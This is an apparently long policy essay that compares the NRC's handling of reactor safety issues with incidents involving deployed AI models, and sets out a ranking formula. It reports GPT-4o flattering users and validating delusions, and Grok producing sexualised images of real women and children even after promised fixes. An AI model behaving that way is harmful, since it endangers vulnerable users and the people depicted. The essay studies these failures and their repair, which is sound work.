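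The reactor shut down automatically about a second later, according to Atomic Insights' *What does the “open phase condition” petition mean for US nuclear plants?*, but the protective equipment did not detect the unbalanced voltage, so the faulty grid supply stayed connected. Some safety equipment tripped, and operators had to intervene to bring the plant to a safe state. Federal Register's *NRC Bulletin 2012-01* (2023), the closing notice published in the US government's official journal, concludes that both the outside and the on-site power systems could no longer perform their safety functions.

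In two other events, a phase was open for many days before anyone noticed. The affected circuits normally carried little or no load, so the fault had no visible effect, but in an emergency the plant would have switched its safety equipment to them.

The NRC described these events in an information notice and then issued a bulletin asking licensees to explain how their existing protection would detect and respond to an open phase. According to an NRC press release, the bulletin covered 104 operating reactors and four licences for new ones, with answers due within 90 days. The replies confirmed that the problem extended across the industry. NRC slides report that every operating plant except Seabrook in New Hampshire was susceptible, because protection that responds to the size of the voltage cannot identify this fault. Earlier licensing reviews had also missed the weakness, which NRC staff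 did not know about before Byron, according to the agency's summary of a public meeting.

| Date | Step |
| --- | --- |
| 30 January 2012 | Byron Unit 2 loses one phase |
| 1 March 2012 | The NRC issues an information notice |
| 27 July 2012 | The NRC issues Bulletin 2012-01 |
| 26 February 2013 | NRC staff summarise the replies |
| 9 October 2013 | NEI presents a voluntary repair programme, to finish by the end of 2017 |
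| 16 March 2015 | NEI moves the target to the end of 2018 |
| 9 March 2017 | The Commission tells its staff to verify the voluntary programme |
| 31 October 2017 | The staff issue inspection instructions |
| 20 September 2018 | NEI moves the target to the end of 2019 |
| 6 June 2019 | NEI adds an option with an alarm and manual action |
| 21 May 2020 | NRC staff find the new option acceptable |
| March 2020 to July 2022 | The NRC sends closure letters for individual reactors |
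| 6 March 2023 | The NRC closes the bulletin |

### A voluntary programme in place of a rule

After reading the replies, the NRC decided that plants needed a way to detect an open phase and respond to it automatically. The industry offered a voluntary programme, with a formal commitment from licensees, and the NRC did not write a new rule. The two sides then disagreed about what the existing rules required. NEI argued that the requirements for protection systems did not apply to the new equipment that disconnects a faulty supply. The NRC staff maintained that plants had to deal with the fault to comply fully with an existing design standard for electric power.

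The staff's position raised the question of whether plants with the flaw could legally keep running. In May 2016, the staff proposed a temporary policy of not enforcing certain requirements that might otherwise force reactors to shut down. According to the NRC's reply to a petition, the petition instead asked the agency to order immediate corrective action or shut the affected plants down. The Commission rejected the staff's proposal in March 2017. It told the staff to check that licensees had carried out the voluntary programme properly, and to close the bulletin once they had verified this for each licensee.

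By then many plants were installing the new equipment. They first ran it in monitoring mode, in which it could detect an open phase but not disconnect anything. The results showed that false detections would often have disconnected a working power supply. NEI first asked for more time to adjust the settings. In 2019 it added an option for the equipment to sound an alarm and for operators to diagnose the fault and disconnect the supply themselves. A plant had to support this choice with a risk evaluation.

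The NRC staff applied the "substantial increase" test from the backfit rule and concluded that requiring automatic disconnection would not meet it. About 65 per cent of operating reactors adopted the manual option. The NRC therefore accepted a less demanding repair than the one it called for in 2013. The decision was defensible because the alarm addresses the failure to notice the fault and avoids needless disconnections, but it makes safety depend on operators responding correctly and in time.

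The proof of repair was a series of inspections under special instructions, followed by a closure letter for each reactor. Inspectors checked whether the licensee had carried out the industry's programme, which the industry had revised three times. Someone who read only the final word "closed" would not know that the required repair had changed.

The letters also show how slowly the work moved. The earliest went out in March 2020 to Seabrook, the one plant that had not been susceptible. Byron's letters are dated April 2021, more than nine years after its insulator broke. Twelve reactors shut down permanently before their operators had dealt with the bulletin. When the NRC closed the bulletin, it still had to inspect the agreed measures at two new reactors, Vogtle Units 3 and 4 in Georgia.

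### Why one repair took so much longer

Engineers knew the cause of the date error from the start. Although equipment differed from plant to plant, they could test for the error in much the same way everywhere, by giving a system the critical dates and checking what it did.

The effects of an open phase depended on each plant's circuit design and how much power its equipment was drawing. A small imbalance could degrade safety equipment, and a large one could disconnect it. Engineers therefore had to model each plant, and an NRC meeting summary records that a software company had developed a new module for this. Plants could not all test their repairs at once by breaking a conductor. The work also had no natural deadline, and the industry's target date slipped by two years.

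A flaw in an AI model's weights is more like the date error, because one set of tests may be enough for every deployer using the same version. The open-phase fault is a closer match for a flaw in how deployers connect the model to their own software.

These two cases cannot show how often the NRC's programme succeeds. They were chosen because they resemble an AI flaw and have a documented end, so the selection leaves out issues that stalled or disappeared without a repair. Both also received unusual attention, with congressional hearings in one case and a petition to shut plants down in the other. The NRC handled them mainly through notices, replies and inspections, so they provide little evidence about the formal programme's screening and assessment stages. Testing the programme would require a random sample of all the issues that entered it, including those the NRC dropped, and a check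 of what the affected plants changed.

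## Flaws found in deployed AI models: who noticed, who was told, who confirmed the repair

The NRC's files on the date error and the open-phase fault show who received each notice, how the plants responded and when the agency closed the matter. For a flaw in a deployed AI model, the fullest record is usually a blog post by the provider. Press reports add what users saw and, occasionally, the result of an outside test.

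Three cases are documented well enough to trace from discovery to repair: an April 2025 update that made ChatGPT flatter its users, faults that degraded Anthropic's Claude models in August and September 2025, and the sexualised images of real people that the Grok chatbot produced from late December 2025.

### ChatGPT's flattery in April 2025

On 24 April 2025, OpenAI began rolling out an update to GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT, and finished the next day. The updated model was sycophantic, meaning that it flattered users and agreed with them whether or not they were right. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) reports that it also fuelled anger, validated doubts and urged impulsive actions, which the company recognised could endanger mental health. OpenAI's published rules for its models explicitly discourage sycophancy, so this was a behavioural flaw. ChatGPT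 had about 500 million weekly users at the time, according to OpenAI's first, shorter account, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

Users noticed almost at once and posted screenshots. By 26 April, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had conceded that the model "glazes too much" (slang for flattery), as The Decoder's *OpenAI rolls back ChatGPT model update after complaints about tone* (2025) reported. OpenAI monitored early usage and feedback over the weekend, concluded by Sunday that something was wrong, and changed the system prompt late that night. On Monday it started to restore the previous version, which took about 24 hours. Free users got the old version first, and paying users got it later on Tuesday.

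The flaw was therefore live for about three days before the first countermeasure and about five days in all. The system prompt change was a workaround like those the NRC accepted for "ready" plants in 1999. OpenAI said the change quickly removed much of the harm, but the tendency to flatter was still in the weights. Mikhail Parakhin, a former Microsoft executive, said publicly at the time that once training has made a model sycophantic, instructions alone cannot easily undo it.

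### Why OpenAI's tests missed it

OpenAI trains models like GPT-4o partly by reinforcement learning, in which a set of reward signals scores the model's answers and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. The April update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial separately, including better use of memory, fresher data and a new reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Such ratings can favor sycophancy because people sometimes prefer an agreeable answer to a correct one. OpenAI's early assessment was that the changes together had weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

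The update then went through the company's usual checks.

| Check before release | Result |
| --- | --- |
| Offline tests on fixed sets of questions | Generally good, but none of the tests required for launch tracked sycophancy |
| Hands-on testing by experts | Some testers thought the behaviour "felt" slightly off; nobody explicitly flagged sycophancy |
| Safety tests that can block a launch | Aimed mostly at harm by malicious users |
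| A/B test, in which a small share of users get the new version | Users seemed to like it |

OpenAI had favourable A/B test results but uneasy testers, and it chose to launch. Slashdot's *How OpenAI Reacted When Some ChatGPT Users Lost Touch with Reality* summarises a New York Times investigation for which reporters interviewed more than 40 current and former employees. They learned that the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone had raised concerns but lost the argument because the A/B test showed users coming back. The public therefore has evidence on this point beyond the company's own account.

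A larger A/B test would only have made OpenAI more confident in the wrong conclusion, because the test measured whether people liked the answers, and flattery makes people like them. The company has since said it will add sycophancy tests to its launch process, let behavioural problems block a launch, and give more weight to testers' impressions even when the metrics look good.

### What the rollback restored

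A rollback fixes a flaw only if the earlier version didn't have it, and there is reason to doubt that here. According to The New York Times' *What OpenAI did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (2025), Altman and other executives received a stream of puzzling emails in March, the month before the update, from people who believed that ChatGPT understood them as no person ever had. OpenAI's *Model release notes* list no GPT-4o update between 27 March and 25 April, so the rollback presumably restored the late-March version.

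The newspaper eventually identified nearly 50 people who had mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT. Nine were hospitalized and three died, as The Decoder's *OpenAI's drive to make ChatGPT more agreeable left it validating user delusions* reports. Some cases fell outside the five days in April, and the conversations did not necessarily cause the crises. But the cases suggest that the April update made an existing tendency more obvious. An NRC inspector who confirmed only that the old version was running again could have missed the larger problem.

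CNN (2025) ran one of the few published checks after the rollback. A journalist asked ChatGPT whether it thought she was a god, and it answered that no evidence supported this in any literal sense. A sensible answer to one extreme question is weak evidence about milder flattery. A week later, in *Is ChatGPT actually fixed now?* (sjadler, 2025), a former head of dangerous-capability testing at OpenAI was still asking whether the company had solved the problem, and what sycophancy tests would have shown if OpenAI had run them.

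### Whether the flaw reached other companies' products

OpenAI told users about the update in its release notes of 25 April, promising "subtle changes" that would make GPT-4o more proactive and better at steering conversations towards productive outcomes. It later admitted that the notes had included too little information and that it had not announced the update more actively because it expected the effect to be slight. OpenAI disclosed the flaw in Altman's posts, the two blog posts and a line in the release notes. The blog posts cover only ChatGPT, so businesses that had built GPT-4o into their products through the API could not learn from them whether they were affected.

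Businesses using a dated snapshot of GPT-4o did not receive the April update. *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles* (2026), a study of the disputes over GPT-4o's retirement, found that the newest dated snapshot was still the one from November 2024. Reports conflict on whether the update reached API customers who used chatgpt-4o-latest, a name that gave them roughly whatever version ChatGPT was using. The Decoder wrote on 26 April that the name still pointed to the most recent ChatGPT model, which would mean that the flaw reached anyone who used it. Neowin's *OpenAI releases improved GPT-4o model with better intelligence and personality* (2025) reported that developers could not yet get the update through the API.

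OpenAI's release notes slightly support Neowin's account. OpenAI listed the March update as also available under the moving name, chatgpt-4o-latest, but mentioned no API release in the April entry. A business that used the name in April 2025 had no official statement to settle the question, whereas a nuclear supplier's defect report must give the number and location of the faulty parts. OpenAI removed chatgpt-4o-latest in February 2026, though it still offers a similar name, chat-latest. In November 2026, OpenAI recommended a different model family in its *Changelog* for products in regular use.

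OpenAI caught a smaller fault itself a few weeks after the GPT-4o rollback. On 6 June 2025 it withdrew a version of o4-mini after its automated monitoring detected a rise in content flags. It had released that version less than a week earlier to improve the length of answers. The one-sentence release note omits what the flagged content was and how many conversations it affected.

### Three faults in the machinery that serves Claude

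Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) traces the faults in Claude to the provider's software for sending requests to servers and turning the model's calculations into text, not to the model's weights. Anthropic runs Claude on several makes of chip and sells access both directly and through two cloud services, Amazon Bedrock and Google's Vertex AI. The faults affected some of these routes much more than others.

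| Fault | Models | Dates | Cloud services |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Requests went to servers set up for much longer texts | Sonnet 4 | From 5 August; Anthropic deployed a fix on 4 September and finished the rollout between 16 and 18 September | Bedrock: at most 0.18% of Sonnet 4 requests; Vertex AI: under 0.0004% |
| Answers contained stray characters or broken code | Opus 4.1, Opus 4, Sonnet 4 | 25 August to 2 September | None |
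| The software sometimes discarded the likeliest next word | Haiku 3.5; probably Opus 3; possibly Sonnet 4 | From 25 August; rollbacks on 4 and 12 September | None |

The first fault initially sent 0.8 per cent of Sonnet 4 requests to the wrong kind of server. On 29 August, a routine change to how Anthropic spread work across its servers increased that share, which reached 16 per cent in the worst hour, on 31 August. About 30 per cent of the people who used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, during the period had at least one message misrouted. Some had far more, because a conversation that reached the wrong kind of server tended to stay there.

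At these percentages, two deployers of the same model could experience one fault very differently. A business sending 1,000 requests a day directly to Anthropic would have had about eight misrouted each day at the initial rate. With the same traffic on Bedrock, it would have had fewer than two a day even at the peak, and on Vertex AI it would have waited more than 250 days for one. If these businesses had shared what they saw, they could have worked out that the model's weights were probably sound. Without that, they had only contradictory complaints, and Anthropic says the same contradictions confused its own engineers.

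Choosing a fixed version of the model would not have protected anyone. A snapshot fixes the weights, and here the weights had not changed.

### A repair that uncovered another fault

The history of the third fault began with an earlier repair. Claude writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. It calculates a probability for every possible next token, and the software picks one of the most likely. On Google's TPU chips, parts of this calculation ran at different levels of numerical precision, so they could produce different answers about which token was most probable, and the software would sometimes drop that token. Anthropic found a version of this problem in December 2024 and installed a workaround.

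In late August 2025, it deployed new code that it believed had removed the cause, and took out the workaround. The workaround had also been hiding a second defect, in a shortcut for finding the most probable tokens. The shortcut sometimes returned completely wrong results, but only with certain models and certain numbers of requests processed together. The same prompt could succeed once and fail the next time, and switching on debugging tools could change the outcome.

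The defective shortcut was in the compiler, the program that translates code for the chips. Anthropic reported it to the compiler's engineers and published a description so that others who used the same shortcut could check their own systems. This resembles a nuclear operator reporting a bad valve to the manufacturer, except that no regulation required Anthropic to do it or the compiler's engineers to warn anyone else.

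### When Anthropic called the faults resolved

Users began complaining in early August. Anthropic could not at first distinguish these complaints from the usual ones, and it opened an investigation only in late August, when they became more frequent and persistent. Its routine tests had not detected the decline, partly because Claude often recovers from an isolated mistake. Privacy rules also limited engineers' access to conversations that users had not submitted as feedback, and would presumably restrict an outside inspector at least as much.

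Anthropic informed people through its public status page. In *Anthropic status*, Willison (2025) notes an early report that Opus 4 and 4.1 had been degraded for 56.5 hours, which fits the dates of the second fault. The first notice to give dates for the misrouting appeared in Anthropic's *Model output quality* (2025) on 9 September, 35 days after that fault began. In it, the company thanked users for detailed reports that had helped isolate the problems.

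That notice said the misrouting had lasted from 5 August to 4 September, a fix had been rolled out, and the incident was resolved. According to the later postmortem, Anthropic deployed the fix on 4 September, but the rollout finished by 16 September on its own platform and Vertex AI, and by 18 September on Bedrock. A customer who read "resolved" on 9 September could therefore still have been using a server without the fix. The status page marked the whole incident resolved on 17 September, a day before the date given for Bedrock.

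The gap was short and the remaining effects may have been tiny, but the NRC's 1999 procedure would not have allowed the issue to be closed before the last platform had the repair. The status page listed only Anthropic's own services as affected. Amazon and Google may have told their customers separately, but a Bedrock customer who relied on that page would have found no mention of Bedrock until the postmortem came out.

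Anthropic names no outside organisation that confirmed the repairs. Its own evidence on the third fault was incomplete because its engineers never managed to reproduce the problem on Sonnet 4, where they reversed the change as a precaution. That was sensible, but without a reproduced failure they could not compare test results from before and after the repair. Anthropic has since developed more sensitive tests and promised to run quality checks continuously on the live system, which might have caught the misrouting.

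### Grok's images of real people

Grok is a chatbot made by Elon Musk's AI company, xAI. It also answers requests publicly through an account on Musk's social network, X. In late December 2025, users began sending that account large numbers of photographs of real women and children and asking it to undress or sexualise them. It often complied and posted the results. *Elon Musk's Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images* (Conger, Freedman and Thompson, 2026) puts the number of sexualised images of women at at least 1.8 million, based on separate estimates by the New York Times and the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group.

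Grok generated sexualized images in public, so nobody needed a sensitive test to find the flaw. Chan (2026) reported in *Elon Musk's Grok chatbot draws global backlash for generating sexualized images* that by 6 January governments around the world were protesting.

On 9 January, xAI limited Grok's image generation to paying subscribers. According to Fortune (2026), this removed the feature from the vast majority of users and made the rest easier to identify, but experts, regulators and victims objected that it did not solve the problem. The model's behaviour did not change, so paying subscribers could still trigger the flaw. On 14 January, X announced measures to stop Grok from undressing real people. *Musk's xAI curbs sexually explicit image generation in Grok* (Kapoor, 2026) describes them as a response to the global backlash. The measures blocked sexualised images in Grok's public posts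 on X and added further limits in unspecified places where such content is illegal.

Officials generally welcomed the announcement, according to a Reuters report carried by the Irish Examiner as *Grok still produces sexualized images*. Reuters' *Despite new curbs, Elon Musk's Grok at times produces sexualized images* (2026) describes how nine of its reporters tested the new restrictions by giving Grok a series of prompts. The public account produced fewer sexualized images than before, but the separate chatbot still produced them, even when reporters warned it that the people shown had not consented, were vulnerable or would be humiliated.

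*New Tests Find Musk's Grok Still Generates Non‑Consensual Sexualized Images*, a summary by the aggregator Particle.news, reports that Grok produced sexualised images for 45 of 55 prompts (82 per cent) in the first round and 29 of 43 (67 per cent) in the second. With so few prompts, the fall could easily be chance. The reporters wrote their prompts to probe for the flaw, so the percentages do not measure how often Grok produced such images in ordinary use. Without a matching test from before the restrictions, nobody can calculate how much they helped. The results do establish that the flaw survived on a route that the announced block on public posts did not cover.

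The reporters also tried comparable requests on systems from OpenAI, Google and Meta, and those systems refused. The news agency thus did a small version of the search that nuclear plants carry out after a bulletin.

xAI did not answer Reuters' detailed questions and repeatedly sent back the message "Legacy Media Lies". It had earlier called the problem "isolated" and said that it was urgently fixing lapses in its safeguards, as Malwarebytes' *Grok continues producing sexualized images after promised fixes* (2026) recounts. Later checks point the other way. NBC News found dozens of new images that users had posted on X within a single month, and NewsX's *Elon Musk's Grok AI under fire* adds that users had discovered ways around the safeguards. Months after the January promises, WIRED found explicit images of famous women among the public creations of Grok Imagine, xAI's image generator. xAI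 removed the links that WIRED had found, according to IBTimes UK's *Grok Continues Hosting Sexualised Deepfakes of Famous Women Months After xAI Pledge*. Deleting known images cleans up after a flaw and does nothing to prevent new ones.

### What the regulators did about Grok

Regulators first asked for information. On 5 January, according to a Futurism timeline, Ofcom, the British media regulator, said it had urgently contacted X and xAI to learn what they had done to comply with their duties, and the European Commission called the content illegal. Ofcom and the Commission then each opened an investigation. The Independent's *Grok generates sexualised images even when told subjects don't consent* mentions Ofcom's.

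Ofcom's first contact resembled an NRC bulletin, but the NRC would normally send the same questions to every operator with a similar design. The early British and European steps concerned X and xAI. An investigation can end in a penalty or an order, but opening one does not set a standard for the repair. Journalists were the first to test the repair systematically.

The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, runs the nearest thing to a shared register of such cases, its incident monitor. The entry *Grok AI Continues to Generate Non-Consensual Sexualized Images Despite Restrictions* (2026) records the Reuters findings in an AI-generated summary, with a warning that it does not represent the OECD's official views. A deployer could learn from the entry that the flaw had persisted. Like an NRC information notice, it requires no reply and includes no procedure for confirming a repair.

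### Comparing the cases

| | GPT-4o, April 2025 | o4-mini, June 2025 | Claude, August to September 2025 | Grok, from December 2025 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| What was shared | New weights in ChatGPT; spread through the API unclear | A new model version | Serving software, with large differences between platforms | Image generation in the X account and the chatbot |
| Who noticed | Users; some testers had doubts before launch | The provider's automated monitoring | Users, weeks before the provider found the causes | Users, journalists and campaigners |
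| Time live | About 5 days, with signs of the same tendency earlier | Less than a week | About 6 weeks for the longest fault | From late December; new images still appearing months later |
| How the provider told people | Posts, two blog accounts, release notes | One sentence in release notes | Status page, then a postmortem | Public announcements |
| What changed | System prompt, then rollback | Rollback | Corrected routing, rollbacks, new code for choosing tokens | Subscribers only, then a block on public posts and local limits |
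| Outside check of the repair | One journalist's question | None reported | None reported | Reuters' tests, which found the flaw still present |

Only Grok's repair faced a systematic outside test, and it failed. We can't infer from this how the other repairs would have done, since Reuters had good reason to suspect Grok, and restoring an earlier version is more dependable than blocking one route to a model. But the failure shows that an announcement can satisfy officials while users can still reach the flaw by another route.

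Cases like these become public because users can see the flaw and take a screenshot of it, whether it is absurd praise, a Thai word in an English answer or an indecent picture. Users would have nothing to post for the hypothetical flaw of false refund reports, or for an AI agent's unauthorised action inside a computer system, where the evidence may exist only in logs. Published cases therefore probably exaggerate how often users are the first to notice a flaw and understate how long an inconspicuous one can last.

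These accounts also depend on what providers choose to publish. Anthropic said that it does not typically share this much technical detail, and its percentages of affected requests come from records that outsiders cannot inspect. When a provider finds and fixes a fault before anyone complains, it may publish only a sentence about it, as happened with o4-mini, or nothing at all.

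## Ranking a model flaw with the nuclear risk-and-cost formula

An agency that received reports of ChatGPT's flattery, Claude's misrouted requests and Grok's images would have to decide which to work on first. The NRC made hundreds of such decisions between 1983 and 1999, with the help of a ratio that compared the cost of a repair with the risk it would remove. A screening process replaced this method in June 1999. The old method is still easier to try on AI, because it requires a number for every input.

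### The ratio and its thresholds

The NRC called its measure the impact/value ratio:

R = C / (N × F × T × D)

- C is the total cost in dollars of developing the solution and carrying it out at every affected plant, including the NRC's own costs.
- N is the number of reactors involved.
- F is the reduction in accident frequency that the repair would bring, in accidents per reactor-year.
- T is the average remaining life of the plants, in years.
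- D is the radiation dose that the public would receive from one such accident, in person-rem.

A rem is a unit of radiation dose, and a dose in person-rem is the sum of the doses many people receive. If a thousand people each receive a tenth of a rem, the total is 100 person-rem. N × F × T × D is the total dose that the repair would prevent on average, and R is the price of preventing one person-rem.

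The staff combined R with a separate measure of risk, usually the reduction in how often a reactor core would be damaged. From September 1995 the rule was as follows.

| Reduction in core damage, per reactor-year | R below $2,000 | R above $2,000 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| More than 10⁻⁴ (1 in 10,000) | HIGH | HIGH |
| 10⁻⁵ to 10⁻⁴ | HIGH | MEDIUM |
| 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁵ | MEDIUM | LOW |
| 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻⁶ | LOW | DROP |
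| Less than 10⁻⁷ | DROP | DROP |

Cost could therefore move an issue by at most one rank. The NRC ranked a serious enough fault HIGH and dropped a trivial one, whatever the repair cost. When an issue affected more than 30 plants, the staff also ranked it by its total effect across all of them, and used that rank if it was higher.

### A reactor example at two prices

Suppose a fault affects 20 reactors with an average of 25 years left to run, and repairing it would prevent two core-damage accidents in every 100,000 reactor-years. Suppose also that D is 2.7 million person-rem, the NRC's figure for one of its standard release categories. That figure is based on 340 people per square mile out to 50 miles from the plant, with no evacuation. About 2.7 million people would live within that radius, so the average dose is roughly one rem per person.

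The 20 reactors have 20 × 25 = 500 reactor-years left. At 2 × 10⁻⁵ per reactor-year, the repair prevents 0.01 accidents on average, which avoids 0.01 × 2.7 million = 27,000 person-rem. If the repair costs $40 million, R is about $1,480 and the issue ranks HIGH. If it costs $80 million, R is about $2,960 and the issue ranks MEDIUM.

The rank changes at a cost of $54 million, which is a small sum for 20 nuclear plants. The NRC valued the electricity lost during a shutdown at $300,000 a day per plant, so closing all 20 for a week would cost $42 million in lost electricity alone. The rank could therefore depend on whether the work could wait for a scheduled refuelling.

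The ranking also depended on the year. Under the NRC's thresholds before mid-1993, a reduction of more than 10⁻⁵ per reactor-year was always HIGH, so this issue would have ranked HIGH at either price. The NRC then raised that threshold tenfold and set the cut-off for R at $1,000, which would have made the issue MEDIUM at either price. When the cut-off doubled in 1995, the issue would have become HIGH again at $40 million, even though nothing had changed at the plants.

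The NRC made the 1993 change because its staff had been spending effort on issues with little result. According to the NRC's *A Prioritization of Generic Safety Issues* (1993), only 3 of the 27 MEDIUM issues resolved by then, and about half of the HIGH ones, had led to a decision to take regulatory action. Some of the others prompted plants to make voluntary improvements, though these were usually marginal for MEDIUM issues.

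The NRC described its own criteria as "neither rigorous nor precise" and let the staff overrule the formula. It kept a hundredfold gap between the risk levels for HIGH and LOW, partly because the estimates were so rough. It valued the method because anyone who disputed a rank could find the assumption they disagreed with.

### The same calculation for a model

An AI counterpart to N × F × T × D would be:

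expected harm = deployments × relevant requests per day × days in service × failure rate × chance that a failure causes harm × severity

The number of deployments replaces the number of reactors, days in service replace remaining reactor life, and severity replaces the radiation dose. The other three terms together replace the accident frequency. Only future days count, as with the NRC's T, because a repair cannot prevent harm that has already happened.

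In the running example, 10,000 deployments produce 1,000 false reports a day, or 30,000 in 30 days. If one in a hundred causes a loss, those reports cause 300 losses.

Ranking the flaw also requires a cost and thresholds, which are invented here. Each loss is a missing $100 refund with a severity of 1. The provider spends $100,000 on the repair and each deployer spends $50 on checking it, so C is $600,000. The cut-off for R is $100 per loss prevented, the value of the refund. A flaw with more than 10,000 losses always ranks HIGH, and each lower band starts at a tenth of the threshold for the band above, as the NRC's did. The table gives the losses and the resulting rank.

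| Chance that a false report causes a loss | 7 more days in service | 30 days | 365 days |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 in 1,000 | 7, DROP | 30, DROP | 365, LOW |
| 1 in 100 | 70, DROP | 300, LOW | 3,650, MEDIUM |
| 1 in 10 | 700, LOW | 3,000, MEDIUM | 36,500, HIGH |

One flaw can thus receive any of the four ranks. Doubling either the time in service or the harm rate doubles the losses. A provider has a fair idea of when it will replace a model, but the harm rate depends on what thousands of businesses use the model for and on whether their customers notice a mistake in time to correct it. In practice the harm rate would decide the rank, and a provider is likely to have less evidence for it than for any other input.

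A provider that replaces its model every month could enter 30 days as the time in service, T, and get a low rank. But if the next model is trained with the same methods, it may well make the same false reports, and T should then be the life of the flaw rather than of one version. ChatGPT's flattery seems to have persisted across versions in this way, since there were signs of it before the April update.

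The NRC's habit of looking at the total across many plants carries over well, since 300 losses across 10,000 deployments is only 0.03 each.

The nuclear practice of counting everyone's costs also applies to model flaws. In the example, the deployers pay $500,000 of the $600,000. If the provider counted only its own $100,000, both MEDIUM results in the table would become HIGH. The figure of $50 per deployer is optimistic, since it covers perhaps an hour of someone's time, and a clinic that has to retest its medicine orders might need days.

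### Harm has no person-rem

Person-rem let the NRC compare a leak that exposes a city to a little radiation with one that exposes a village to a lot. The unit was imperfect even for reactors, because the staff generally did not separately estimate damage to property around a plant and relied on cautious dose figures to account for it. Still, a reactor accident harms the public mainly through radiation, while the harms from a single AI flaw can have very little in common.

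Suppose 3 of the 300 losses are missed doses of medicine and the other 297 are missing refunds. If a missed dose counts as much as 100 refunds, the total is 597 and the flaw stays LOW. If it counts as much as 10,000 refunds, the total is 30,297 and the flaw is HIGH whatever the repair costs. Both weights are defensible, depending on the medicine, and measuring the model would not help anyone choose between them.

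The existing systems for reporting AI flaws don't supply a common way to weigh different harms against each other. Longpre and colleagues compared the categories used by 12 of these systems. OpenAI's form for reporting content and the OECD's incident monitor classify reports by harm. CISA, the US government's cybersecurity agency, classifies them by impact, and a programme run by Mozilla classifies them by the attacker's tactics. CERT, a centre that coordinates responses to software vulnerabilities, is listed as having no taxonomy. Reports filed under one system are hard to translate into another. Even a shared list of harms would not be enough, because the formula also requires a relative weight for each kind of harm.

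Academics whom Longpre and colleagues consulted also wanted severity ratings to distinguish harm to individuals from harm to society. The formula cannot do this because it adds up separate losses. For example, it can include the cost of 300 missing refunds, but not the harm done if customers stop believing any automated confirmation.

### What the average leaves out

The NRC knew how many reactors there were and when each licence expired. A model provider can count the requests that pass through its own API, but not those sent to downloaded copies, and a cloud reseller may hold the figures for its own customers. This problem is manageable, because a twofold error in the number of deployments causes a twofold error in the total. It is worse not to know what the deployments do, because the provider then has to guess the harm rate.

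A guessed harm rate also makes R misleading. If the rate is equally likely to be 1 in 1,000 or 1 in 10, 30 days bring either 30 losses or 3,000. The average of 1,515 losses gives an R of about $400, but the two possible values of R are $20,000 and $200, which average $10,100. The NRC warned its staff about this difference, which arises whenever the denominator is very uncertain. The rank is MEDIUM either way here because cost can move it by only one step, but a provider that quoted "$400 per loss prevented" could understate the average R by a factor of 25.

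Harms can also happen all at once. In the example, the model handles 10 million requests a day and makes an average of 1,000 false reports. Suppose instead that it normally reports accurately, but on one day in 10,000 some event, such as a change to a widely used payment system, causes a false report on every request. The average is still 1,000 a day, but in a given month there is a 0.3 per cent chance of 10 million false reports, and otherwise there are none. The formula gives these two flaws the same score, although most people would want to treat them very differently.

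The nuclear version has this weakness too. In the reactor example, the 27,000 person-rem is an average of a 1 per cent chance of 2.7 million person-rem and a 99 per cent chance of none. But two reactors with the same bad valve will rarely both have an accident on the same day, whereas deployments that run the same weights and depend on the same outside service could easily fail within the same hour.

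Attackers can also raise the failure rate. Where possible, the NRC based its frequencies on operating experience, which works because, sabotage aside, a valve doesn't stick more often once people have read about the fault. A model's failure rate can rise as soon as somebody finds wording that triggers the failure. For example, a fraudster might want written confirmation of a refund that the shop never agreed to. If one prompt produces this half the time, and people send it 10,000 times a day, it adds 5,000 false reports to the usual 1,000. The measured rate of one in 10,000 came from customers who were not trying to cause the failure, so it is little help in estimating how often attackers will cause it.

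### When nobody can estimate the risk in time

Under the old ranking method, uncertainty could raise an issue's priority. The NRC ranked an issue HIGH if the uncertainty was unusually large and a pessimistic estimate pointed to an important safety concern. It also told its staff to consider whether an ill-defined problem should at least get the resources needed to understand it.

The reforms the NRC planned in 2007 treated uncertainty quite differently, excluding issues whose risk could be established only through long-term research. The NRC presented this exclusion as consistent with its existing procedures, so it may have been more a clarification than a change. The NRC's 2009 directive adopted the principles of the reforms, and the exclusion is still among the criteria in the 2015 version.

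This division of labour is reasonable for reactors, because the NRC can pass an excluded issue to its researchers and checks separately for immediate dangers. The criteria also allow a qualitative judgement when the risk can't be quantified, so an issue can still meet them without a number.

For AI, the exclusion would remove a large share of behavioural flaws, including some of the worst. The failure rate, one part of the risk, is quick to measure. In the running example, a million test requests would produce about 100 false reports, enough to estimate the rate to within about 20 per cent. The harm rate takes longer to measure because someone has to find out what happened to the customers.

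ChatGPT's flattery would probably fail the test, because researchers could need years to work out how many of the reported mental health crises it caused and how many more to expect. The Claude faults would do better, since Anthropic could count the misrouted requests, though it couldn't easily measure the harm from worse answers. Grok's images would pass, because making the image was itself the harm and anyone could see it. So the test would select flaws whose harm is easy to count, and ease of counting is a poor guide to how bad a flaw is.

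The word "long-term" is also a problem because a model may be out of service before a two-year study ends, and by then its successor could have the same flaw. A study of that length is tolerable for nuclear plants with 25 years left to operate.

### Ranking by the worst credible outcome

An alternative is to rank a flaw by the worst harm it could credibly cause, regardless of the harm rate. This is fast and accounts for harms that occur together. It also suits flaws like flattery, where the possible harm is clear long before anyone knows how common that harm is.

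A general-purpose model has so many uses that almost every flaw could have a terrible outcome in one of them. A false report of success could stop a patient's medicine, and a stray character in an answer could corrupt a dosage. If every flaw ranks HIGH, the ranking doesn't help anyone decide what to do first. The NRC had a mild version of this problem even though it estimated probabilities. Before 1993, about half of its HIGH issues ended without regulatory action.

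"Credible" therefore needs a strict definition. One workable standard would require that the deployment exists and that someone has reproduced the failure in it or in a close copy. A scenario set in a hypothetical hospital would not be enough.

An older NRC practice would also help. When an issue affected classes of plant very differently, the NRC set its priority by the class for which a solution was most worthwhile and urgent, and could then apply a new requirement to that class alone. For AI, this suggests first sorting deployments into classes by their worst credible outcome, then using the formula only to rank flaws within each class, where the harms are similar enough to add up. The false reports would then rank HIGH for clinics that order medicines and perhaps LOW for restaurants that take bookings. To act on those ranks, the provider would need to know which of its 10,000 deployers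 are clinics.

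## Who could issue a notice about an AI model, and to whom

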